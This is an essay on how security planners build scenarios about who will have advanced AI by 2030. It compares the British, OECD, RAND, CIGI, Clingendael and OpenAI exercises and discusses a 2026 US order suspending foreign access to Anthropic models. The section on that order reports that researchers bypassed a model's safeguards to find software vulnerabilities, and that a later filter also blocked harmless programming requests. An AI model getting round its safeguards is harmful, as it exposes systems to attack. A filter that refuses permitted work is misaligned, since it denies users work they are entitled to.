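# Scenarios of who will have advanced AI and how widely it will spread, in security forecasting

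## Foresight, forecasting and the basic terms

Security planners who work on artificial intelligence (AI) try to prepare for AI systems far more capable than today's. Much of their work concerns which states, companies and private groups will be able to build or use the most advanced systems, and how soon others will catch up. Nobody can predict this with much confidence, even four years ahead, so planners write several contrasting accounts of the future, called scenarios, and check their plans against each. Since 2023, the British government, a Canadian institute working with Canada's government, the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich states) and several other research institutes have produced sets of such scenarios, most of them covering the period to 2030.

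An official in The Hague may have to advise this year, without waiting until 2030, on whether ministries should sign long contracts for American AI services, how far Dutch computing plans should depend on the European Union's, and how much to spend on protecting hospitals and ports from cyberattack. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025), published by Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, addresses this problem. A few mostly American companies own the most widely used models, and Clingendael notes that a shift to freely available ones could reduce Europe's dependence. Hostile states and criminals could use those models too. A long contract that looks prudent if a few American firms stay ahead may therefore look wasteful if everyone can download something as good, because the money might have been better spent on protecting hospitals from cyberattack.

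A British defence official faces longer commitments, such as the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear weapons. They deter only while an enemy cannot find them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, considers an American case in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's life. The factor of ten is an assumption rather than an estimate, but a navy has to order the boats before anyone knows whether it is right.

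### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast attaches a probability to a stated event by a stated date. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 50 per cent, but a long record of such forecasts can be tested, because about half of the events to which a good forecaster gives even odds should happen.

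Forecasting an event only works if everyone will recognise it when it happens, and with AI they may not. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level. Pavel and colleagues define it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Another RAND study, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), requires only that it match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This second definition is easier to meet, so planners can learn little from the probability of meeting it about how likely AI is to meet the first.

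A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out likelihood altogether, and the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) assigns no probabilities. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to temporarily stop judging which future is most likely and consider what would follow from each one.

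British officials also wrote their scenarios as if the British government would take no new action. GO-Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), acknowledges that this is unrealistic. The assumption lets a department add its own proposed policy to each scenario and see where it helps and where it fails. A forecaster, however, has to predict what the government will do, because its actions are part of what will happen.

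In practice the two kinds of work overlap. Hobbs and colleagues extended past trends in AI performance to make their scenarios more concrete. Others ask experts what they expect. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* describes a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about AI and the global order in 2035. An official can read such a survey alongside a set of scenarios, but the number of scenarios in which something happens does not show how likely it is, so a cyberattack that appears in three scenarios out of five is not necessarily 60 per cent likely.

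### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk covers cases where we know the possible outcomes and can put odds on them, as an insurer does with house fires, while uncertainty covers cases where we have no sound basis for the odds. GO-Science uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and holds that more data or calculation won't resolve it.

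Even a carefully measured trend can leave a planner close to that position. METR, an American group that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, give a doubling time of seven months. GO-Science quotes figures that rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. If the slower rate continued for four years from the 12-hour mark, models would complete tasks of about 1,400 hours, or some eight months of full-time work. At the faster rate, the tasks would take several hundred working years. Neither number is very reliable as a prediction, since the tests cover tidy software problems and either trend could change. But a planner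 who wanted a single expected value for 2030 would have to choose one of them or a value somewhere in the very wide range between them.

Pruet and colleagues are more hopeful about what research can settle. They list technical questions that AI developers could help answer, such as how the cost of training and running the best models will change. GO-Science's position seems too strong for questions like this, because better measurement would narrow the range of plausible answers. It is more convincing where the answer depends on decisions nobody has made yet, such as whether the US government will let its allies use the best American models.

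An official can still choose without agreed odds. In an invented case, a Dutch ministry can rent an American developer's best model, worth 10 points if the service continues and nothing if the US government cuts it off, or run a weaker model on its own machines, worth 6 points either way. If *p* is the chance that the service continues, renting has an expected value of 10*p*, which is the better option when *p* is above 0.6. If the ministry's advisers put *p* anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, expected value doesn't settle the choice. The ministry can instead compare regrets, the points it would lose by having chosen wrongly. It could lose up to 6 points by renting and up to 4 by running its own model, so running its own is the more robust choice. RAND researchers have developed methods for this sort of problem, called decision-making under deep uncertainty, and Pavel and colleagues place their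 scenarios in that tradition.

A government that ignored the odds and prepared equally for every future it could imagine would spend a great deal on remote ones. Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose high-impact futures over likely ones, arguing that even a small chance of enormous damage can call for a response. This is reasonable, but it depends on some rough sense of how small the chance is. A government therefore still has to judge likelihood when it draws up a budget, whether or not it writes that judgment down.

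### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist, made scenarios a tool of security planning at RAND in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so analysts had no past cases to count. Kahn wrote out chains of events by which a crisis might grow into a war and looked for the points where a different decision would have changed the outcome. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, defines a scenario roughly as a hypothetical sequence of events built to draw attention to causes and decision points.

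Pierre Wack took the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, he admitted that Shell's first scenarios had failed. They set out different outcomes for uncertainties that managers already knew about, and gave the managers nothing to act on. Later sets started from what Wack called predetermined elements, which were developments already under way whose effects had yet to appear. For example, some oil exporters were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had a reason to keep oil in the ground. Shell's managers had therefore seen a scenario in which prices rose sharply before the oil shock of 1973, although people still argue over how much this helped them.

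Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, helped popularise a simpler method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). A group starts from a decision it has to make and lists the forces that could affect the result. It ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and keeps the two that score highest on both. Each becomes an axis between two plausible extremes. The axes form a matrix of four combinations, and the group writes a story for each and lists early signs that the world is moving that way. The matrix is easy to teach and remember, but it reduces everything that matters to two dimensions, so the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, looked for a method that could handle more when it wrote *The future of AI*.

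RAND developed assumption-based planning, which starts from a plan rather than a possible future. As James Dewar and colleagues set it out in 1993, analysts list what the plan takes for granted, ask which of those assumptions could fail, and choose signposts, which are observable events or measures that would warn that an assumption is failing. For the Dutch ministry, one assumption would be that an American supplier will keep serving European customers, and a signpost might be a new American licensing rule. Pavel and colleagues drew on this technique for their AI scenarios.

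### What the technical terms mean

A present-day AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Hobbs and colleagues describe how training uses a large body of data to adjust these numbers little by little so that the model gets better at its objective. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so someone who copies them and has suitable hardware and software can run the model without repeating the training.

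Training a model takes compute, meaning processing power, and so does every later use of it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Pruet and colleagues put the total increase for the largest models at more than ten billion times. The cost of this much compute keeps most states and companies from competing to build the best systems. Running a finished model takes far less compute, but a country that wants millions of people to use one all day still needs many chips.

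A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given date. A frontier model of 2026 will probably be unremarkable by 2030, but anyone who still has its weights will be able to do whatever was possible with it in 2026, and perhaps more with better software around it. For a security official, the question of who is at the frontier is therefore separate from the question of who can do a particular dangerous thing.

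The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and receive only the model's answers. The developer can charge for each use, watch for abuse, or block a customer. With an open-weight model, outsiders can download the weights and run the model themselves. Under the GO-Science glossary's definition, a model is open-weight even if the developer keeps the training data and full source code private. Several of the scenario exercises use "open source" for such models, though strictly that term requires more than releasing the weights. Release is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

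Distillation makes the distinction between closed and open models less sharp, because it can copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. An engineer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model on them, often at much lower cost. Developers use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Rivals can use it too, so keeping weights secret only partly protects a lead.

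### The main exercises

Eight pieces of work supply most of the evidence on how planners think about access to AI and its spread. GO-Science produced two sets of scenarios. It wrote the first in a hurry in 2023, for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, but didn't publish it until April 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up a workshop that their institute, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The OpenAI paper is included for its interviews, although it contains only brief illustrations and no full scenarios.

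| Exercise | Date | Horizon | Participants | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | Written 2023, published April 2025 | 2030 | More than 70 experts from industry, universities and policy | 5 |
| CFG | August 2024 to April 2025 | About 2029 | Own staff and an outside expert group | 5, each with two endings |
| RAND: Pavel and colleagues | 2025 | Long run, after AGI | 26 interviews | 8 |
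| Clingendael | Workshop May 2025, report November 2025 | Five years ahead | Expert workshop and interviews | 3 |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office: Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Workshop March 2025, report 2026 | 2030 | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | 5 |
| OECD: Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | 2030 | 9 expert interviews, then review by an expert group | 4, with eight variants |
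| OpenAI: Pruet and colleagues | February 2026 | None fixed | 18 named interviewees | None in full |
| GO-Science, second set | June 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 13 government bodies and 16 named outside experts | 5 |

The groups differ in background as well as size. The OECD's nine interviewees were specialists in computer science or robotics. OpenAI, which sells the technology under discussion, interviewed mostly current or former American security officials and heads of national laboratories. RAND's team warns that it spoke mainly to AI experts, whose interest in the technical side may have influenced the results.

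The groups also had links to one another. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is also among the outside experts whom GO-Science thanks. The UK's AI Security Institute helped produce the second British set, and the OECD interviewed one of the institute's staff. CFG took the publication of the first British set, which was built with a similar method, as support for its own choice of method. Agreement among these exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight teams that had never read or advised one another.

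## How interviews and workshops find the key uncertainties

Hundreds of factors could affect who has advanced AI in 2030, but a set of scenarios can vary only a few of them. Planners call those few key uncertainties, or "critical uncertainties" in GO-Science's terms. A key uncertainty must both matter a great deal to the outcome and be something whose course nobody can yet predict with confidence.

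### What passes the tests

Take again the Dutch ministry that must choose between renting an American model and running a weaker one on its own machines. Its advisers might score three factors from 1 to 5 (the scores are invented):

| Factor | Importance | Uncertainty | What the planners do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the US government lets European customers keep using the best American models | 5 | 5 | Vary it between scenarios |
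| Whether the best models of 2030 are better than today's | 5 | 1 | Assume it in every scenario |
| Which American developer tops a public ranking of models in June 2030 | 1 | 5 | Leave it out |

GO-Science treats progress in AI much as it is treated in the middle row. Even the lowest score on its capability scale represents systems substantially better than today's, so all its scenarios include some improvement in AI and differ in how fast it happens.

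A factor can be a key uncertainty for one group but not for another. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios to its own work, it treated high AI capability as a fixed assumption. Its planners wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, so a future without it wouldn't have helped them. A factor's status can also change over time. The Centre for Future Generations, which finished its scenarios in April 2025, considered whether more than a billion people would use AI every week. By October 2025, according to GO-Science, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users. Anyone compiling a list after that would have put a billion users closer to the middle row of the table than to the top one.

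The GO-Science glossary adds that the axes should be independent of each other. If two axes each have two equally likely ends and are independent, each of the four combinations has a 25 per cent chance. But if each end of one axis occurs with a particular end of the other 90 per cent of the time, two combinations have a 45 per cent chance each and the other two only 5 per cent each. A team that writes four equally detailed scenarios then puts half its effort into two that have a combined chance of 10 per cent.

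The key uncertainties about AI are hard to separate because they affect one another. GO-Science describes in an annex how its own uncertainties are linked. Faster progress would probably come from large companies with vast amounts of data and compute, so it would tend to narrow access. Wider access through open-weight models would tend to weaken security, because authorities find these models harder to monitor and users can easily remove their safeguards.

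The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions and kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped "upstream" factors such as a public backlash, which would matter mainly by making an international treaty or a halt to larger models more likely. It also dropped "downstream" factors such as job losses, which depend largely on how much AI systems can do on their own. Some of the nine still overlapped. One is a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and another is an American lead over China of less than a year. An American company a year ahead of all its competitors would also be a year ahead of China's best, so the team later removed combinations that included both factors but no international agreement.

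Complete independence is probably an unrealistic requirement for any list of uncertainties about AI. It seems more useful to require only that every combination of extremes be possible, and that planners mark the combinations they think unlikely.

### From interviews to a short list

Interviews and workshops provide material for the early steps of the textbook method that Schwartz popularised. Fraunhofer ISI (2026), a German innovation research institute, teaches these steps as scanning for influences and trends, then assessing each one.

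The organisers first decide whom to invite. The health department consulted AI companies, clinicians, regulators, academics, its own staff and other parts of government. Clingendael brought in people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota included intelligence officials. Different participants tend to notice different things. A model developer may know how quickly rivals can copy a technique, but a hospital manager is more likely to know what would happen on the wards if a supplier withdrew its service.

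Interviewers then need questions that don't suggest the answers. GO-Science's handbook, the *Futures Toolkit*, describes seven that Shell pioneered. In one, the interviewer asks what the interviewee would most like to find out from somebody who had seen the future. People tend to choose something that is both important to them and unknown, so this question covers both tests. Others cover what a good and a bad outcome would look like, and which decisions have to be made now.

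The health department's work is the documented example of the next step, turning interviews into data. Its team anonymised the interview transcripts, coded them by attaching short labels to passages, and analysed them by theme. If a clinician said her hospital could no longer go back to paper records, a coder might label the passage "no fallback". The coder might label someone else's worry about a sudden price rise "supplier power". After labelling every transcript, coders group related labels into themes, and these two might both go under dependence on suppliers.

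Two people can code the same passage differently, so careful teams have a second person repeat some of the coding. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of passages on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6, or 60 per cent of the possible improvement on chance. The published case study reports neither a measure of agreement nor the number of interviews. The department used its interviews later in the process than the textbook order. It already had its uncertainties from GO-Science, and it asked interviewees whether the resulting scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and risks each would bring.

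Grouping the factors requires judgement, because one heading can combine factors that move in opposite directions. GO-Science puts market structure, price, the gap between open and closed models, and access to capital under "distribution and model access". In one of its scenarios, two American companies dominate the market but AI remains affordable for most purposes, and the whole heading gets the lowest possible score. A ministry worried about its budget would interpret that score very differently from one worried about American leverage.

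Once the factors are grouped, participants score them, as in the ministry's table, and outsiders review the result. GO-Science's 16 named outside experts included staff of Google DeepMind and IBM, and GO-Science changed its list in response to peer reviewers' comments. Two expert groups commented on Clingendael's draft, one of them Clingendael's own council on general-purpose AI.

In several of the security exercises, the organisers departed from this order by choosing the uncertainties before the workshop began. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted theirs from a background paper that participants received in advance. At Clingendael's workshop, participants saw a diagram with both axes already labelled. This leaves more of the day for discussing consequences, which may be what officials most want from a workshop. But such workshops provide little independent evidence that the organisers chose the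 right uncertainties, because participants given a finished diagram seldom ask for a different one.

### Clingendael's two axes

Clingendael combined expert interviews, published literature and workshop exercises in its study for the Dutch intelligence and security service (AIVD) and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. It first listed ten points about the present state of AI, then identified two main uncertainties. One is how much access the Netherlands, the EU and the public have to the most advanced AI, for example through open models. The other is "ubiquitousness", or how far AI becomes part of everything. That depends on whether manufacturers build it into everyday devices and whether agentic AI, which pursues goals without step-by-step instructions, does what technology companies promise.

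Clingendael says it chose these two because they directly shape the balance of power between states and non-state actors, and how far the Netherlands can act without relying on others. This is a good argument that they are important. Clingendael does little to show that they are uncertain beyond calling them "known unknowns", though its remark that nobody knows how mature AI technology is gives some support.

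The label on the ubiquitousness axis covers both how widely people use AI and how far AI systems develop, so a world where AI improves quickly but people use it little has no obvious place on the diagram. The team then added the availability of open-source models as a third dimension, although it had already named open models as a route to access. A shift towards open models would therefore move a scenario along two dimensions at once.

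A note in the Clingendael report lists futures the team left aside, including the collapse of an AI investment bubble, Chinese or American dominance, and a breakthrough in quantum computing. The study also excluded artificial general intelligence. The report dates the workshop to 8 April 2025 in the note on its baseline and to May 2025 everywhere else, so it is unclear whether there were two workshops or one date is wrong.

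### GO-Science's list and its revision

GO-Science consulted 70 or more experts for both its first scenarios and a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI. It named five critical uncertainties in 2023. For the 2026 edition, it decided that these still covered the main questions and adjusted them in response to peer review.

| 2023 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | Gained "constraints", such as shortages of compute or data |
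| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access | Lost "constraints"; new title |
| Safety | Security | New title |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption | Lost the effect on jobs; new title |
| Part of "use" | Labour displacement | Became a separate uncertainty |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation | New title |

GO-Science moved constraints because they affect capability more directly than they affect access, and changed the titles to make them clearer. The access heading used to begin with who controls AI systems. It now begins with how concentrated frontier development will be among companies and countries, and how long a lead will last. It also explicitly compares open and closed systems.

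Moving the constraints is useful because a shortage of chips can now slow progress in a scenario without automatically lowering its score for access. One of the 2026 scenarios, for example, has the lowest score for capability and the highest for distribution. The separation is incomplete, however, because a chip shortage also limits who can use existing models. In another scenario, GO-Science says under the distribution heading that limited compute restricts access to the most capable systems.

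Labour displacement became a separate uncertainty so that readers would not confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. This makes the list clearer but the axes less independent, since GO-Science accepts that AI could displace many workers only if firms adopted it widely. Firms could still adopt AI widely and keep their staff, as they mostly do in one of the scenarios, so only one of the four extreme combinations, high displacement with low adoption, is practically ruled out.

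The published explanation leaves out another change. The 2023 summary raised misuse of AI under "use", whereas the 2026 summary puts malicious use under security. This matters when comparing the two editions' security scores, because a wave of AI-assisted crime would now lower a score that used to depend mainly on how well the systems themselves behaved.

It is also easy to read too much into the list's survival. The 70 experts helped with the hurried original work, which GO-Science admits may have missed evidence or perspectives. For the new edition, officials reviewed the old list and rewrote its supporting evidence with help from workshops and reviewers. That is a reasonable way to update scenarios that departments already use, but a new group starting from scratch might have produced a different list.

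### OpenAI's interviews

Pruet and colleagues wanted to learn what information from AI developers would be most useful to people responsible for national security. They interviewed security leaders and some experts on the economics of AI. The 18 people they thank include H. R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser; the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory; the president of RAND; and OpenAI's own chief economist.

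From the interviews and earlier studies they produced a table of technical uncertainties, arranged by three ways in which AI could change relations between states. It could alter deterrence and the use of force, the resources that make a nation powerful, or a state's ability to understand its rivals. Four questions about resources bear most directly on who will have advanced AI:

- whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power;
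- how far the compute that a nation has for running models will shape its economic growth and military advantage;
- how much computing and research it will take to reach important levels of AI capability;
- how the cost of training and running frontier models will change.

The table lists diffusion as a reason for asking these questions. According to the paper, the answers are likely to determine how fast, and by what routes, capabilities spread. The reasoning is mostly about cost. If an important capability needs far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach it. If it needs very little, small groups might be able to develop destabilising weapons.

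Keeping only questions that AI developers could help answer suits the paper's purpose, but it excludes much of what the interviewees considered important. They often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Yet no question in the table covers how well armed forces absorb AI, or whether Washington will let its allies use the best American models.

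### Access under other names

All of these lists contain something close to access, though each team measures it differently.

| Exercise | Closest factor to access | Treatment of how widely people use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clingendael | Whether the Netherlands, the EU and the public can get the newest AI | Part of "ubiquitousness" |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Distribution and model access | A separate uncertainty, adoption |
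| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Number of frontier developers and the distance between them | Listed among "other variables" |
| Centre for Future Generations | Three yes-or-no factors: a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and powerful open-weight models | Dropped as a result of other factors |
| Pruet and colleagues | Compute needed for important capabilities, and its cost | Prominent in the interviews, absent from the table |

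Cass-Beggs and da Mota differ most from the others. Their third variable, after capability and the extent to which humans can control AI, runs from many developers at the frontier, through one each in the United States and China, to a single developer with a lead that others cannot close. The number of developers alone would not be enough, since three companies a month apart compete differently from three companies two years apart. They leave out wider access because, under the two tests, they judge it too certain to be worth varying. They expect less advanced systems to be available to almost everyone on every path they consider.

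Their choice fits their main concern, which is conflict or tyranny arising from AI far beyond human ability, because there it matters a great deal whether one government or ten have such a system. The variable would serve the Dutch ministry less well. It has the same value whether two companies sell their best models to every country or only to their own governments, and the ministry's decision depends on that difference.

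### Weak points and remedies

Small groups can miss things entirely. If one expert in ten would raise a particular factor, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen experts would mention it is 0.9 to the power *n*. That is 15 per cent for 18 interviews, about 4 per cent for 30, and well under 1 per cent for 70. But none of these exercises chose its experts at random, so inviting people from a wider range of backgrounds would do more good than inviting more people. Another 50 interviewees with the same mostly American background as OpenAI's might still not have brought up an ally's fear of losing access.

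Sponsors also influence the result, sometimes legitimately. Dutch agencies commissioned Clingendael's study, so one of its axes measures Dutch and European access. An uncertainty's importance depends on who is making the decision, and an official in Nairobi or Seoul would need to redraw that axis. OpenAI's position is more awkward because it sells access to models that need enormous compute, and it would benefit if governments came to see compute as a foundation of national power. Pruet and colleagues treat whether compute is such a foundation as an open question, and they warn that a nation could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. Even so, it would help to see whether a group that doesn't sell AI raises the same questions.

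In a workshop, junior participants may hesitate to contradict a senior official, and whoever speaks first can frame the discussion for everyone else. The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An intelligence officer can speak more freely under this rule, but it doesn't reduce pressure inside the room, where everybody can see who is talking. Outsiders also can't tell whether a concern came from someone who had seen evidence for it or from someone with a product to promote.

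The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, deals with that pressure. Experts score the factors separately and in writing. An organiser sends everyone the spread of scores and the reasons for them, without names, and invites them to revise their answers. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing much. An expert who gave the theft of model weights a 2 for importance might read a colleague's argument that one theft could let a rival catch up overnight, and raise the score to 4. The procedure is slow, and people may move towards the middle just to avoid defending an unusual answer. The Centre for Future Generations drew on the method when it gathered several rounds of structured feedback from outside experts. A quicker precaution for a one-day workshop is to have all the participants write down their own uncertainties before anyone shows them a diagram.

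Disagreement can also disappear when organisers write up the results. If five experts all score a factor 3 for importance, the average is 3, but it is also 3 if two score it 1, one scores it 3 and two score it 5. A team that keeps only factors averaging 4 or more will drop the factor in both cases, even though two of the five experts in the second case think it vital. Publishing the spread of scores would solve this, as would a short list of factors that a minority wanted to keep. Pruet and colleagues preserve some disagreement by printing opposite views side by side. They do this for the question of whether AI will speed up science, pairing the Microsoft chief executive's hope of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could leave whole fields stuck with flawed theories.

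Some of the exercises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. OpenAI's paper names its interviewees but doesn't list the questions or explain how the answers became a table, so readers can't tell whether a given uncertainty came from the interviews or the earlier studies. Clingendael describes the kinds of people at its workshop without naming them, and prints the diagram they saw. GO-Science names its outside experts and explains most of its revisions. The Centre for Future Generations is the most open about how it selected factors, because it gives its reasons for rejecting individual ones. For instance, it dropped rapid uptake of AI, arguing that uptake depends on capability, competition and safety. An official who thinks that armed forces or hospitals could fail to use even excellent models can find that decision and put the factor back.

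## What it means to have access to advanced AI

A Dutch ministry could rent an American AI model or run a weaker one on its own machines, and it would have access to AI either way. The US government could cut off the rented model within hours, but could do almost nothing to stop the ministry from using the other. Scenario teams often group these two situations together, so planners need to distinguish the meanings of "access" before they can use the term.

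### Six levels of access

In the broadest sense, people or organisations have access to advanced AI if they can build it, run it or use it, whether on their own terms or with someone else's permission. The table is ordered from most control to least.

| Level | Who controls it | Main costs | How an actor could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | The developer, subject to its home government and its chip suppliers | Chips, electricity, data and researchers | Suppliers refuse to sell more chips, or investors stop paying |
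| Holding a closed model's weights | Whoever has the copy, subject to local law | Secure servers, and any fee to the developer | A government with power over the holder forbids their use |
| Running an open-weight model on one's own compute | The owner of the machines | Chips, electricity and skilled staff | The machines fail or the owner can't replace them |
| Using a closed model through its developer | The developer and its home government | A fee for each use | The developer closes the account, by choice or under orders |
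| Using it late, or with functions removed | The developer, its home government and anyone who vets users | Usually the same fee, plus the wait or the refused work | The developer or government tightens the terms |
| No use | Nobody | Work that others can do and this actor can't | Nothing is left to lose |

Very few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models. GO-Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and one American company, Nvidia, has 92 per cent of the market for the graphics processors that most developers use. Renting access to a model is far cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices for its best models of $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent and $40 per million received. An analyst who sent 200,000 tokens of reports and received a 20,000-token assessment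 would pay $2.40. A ministry that did this a thousand times a day would spend less than $900,000 a year.

The cost of running an open-weight model lies in between. The weights are often free, but the ministry needs chips, electricity and staff to maintain the system, and it pays for most of this even on days when nobody uses the model. Self-hosting therefore suits heavy, steady use better than occasional questions.

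*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Developers can still withhold their next model, however. In Take-Off, the GO-Science scenario with the fastest progress, leading developers stop releasing open weights to protect their secrets and limit misuse. Everyone keeps the open models they already have, which remain highly capable but fall further behind the best.

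The table ranks access by control, not by the quality of the model. A ministry that switches from renting the best American model to running an open-weight one moves up a level but may get worse answers. A planner needs to record control and quality separately, because a single access score can't represent both.

### The American restrictions of 2026

In June 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from an American model, a risk that had until then appeared mostly in planners' scenarios. On 9 June, the American developer Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack.

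Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

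The department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of goods and technology abroad. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so they could stop a foreign engineer in San Francisco from using a model that her employer had trained. The term for this, "deemed export", appears in the letter that later lifted the restrictions, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic still needed its government's permission, even though it had the highest level of access in the table.

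The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order took Fable off the market, but the ability that had caused the alarm remained available in other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government offered little to counter it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. This makes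 the next order very hard for foreign customers to predict.

The government restored access in stages, letting Anthropic return Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Anthropic had also added a filter to Fable that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it more often blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming too.

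According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Customers kept the models they were already using, but most had to wait for GPT-5.6 even though it was ready.

Meanwhile, the government was building a more regular system. An executive order of 2 June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would show the government their models up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The government reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued to obtain information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's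 secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October the text was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

The last point matters a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model came out. Part of the British state could therefore examine the model before British companies could buy it. A framework that barred such sharing would end that early access, even if British customers received every later model on release day.

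The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The events of June support that view, since any developer considering refusal now knows that the government has already taken one company's best models off the market. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell what the formal consequences of refusing would be.

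### Whose access

The thirty-day preview gives the American government access that the American public doesn't have. Planners need to assess access separately for at least four groups: a state, its companies, its public, and hostile groups such as criminal gangs or terrorists. The first three mostly get their models by buying them, passing vetting or making agreements. A hostile group can download open weights, open an account under a false identity, or try to get around a closed model's safeguards.

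These groups' positions can move in opposite directions. Shutting down Fable took it away from companies and the public everywhere, and from any criminals who had been using it, but did not affect models that had already been downloaded. The framework similarly excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It can delay a bank's purchase of a closed American model without delaying a gang's download of an open Chinese one.

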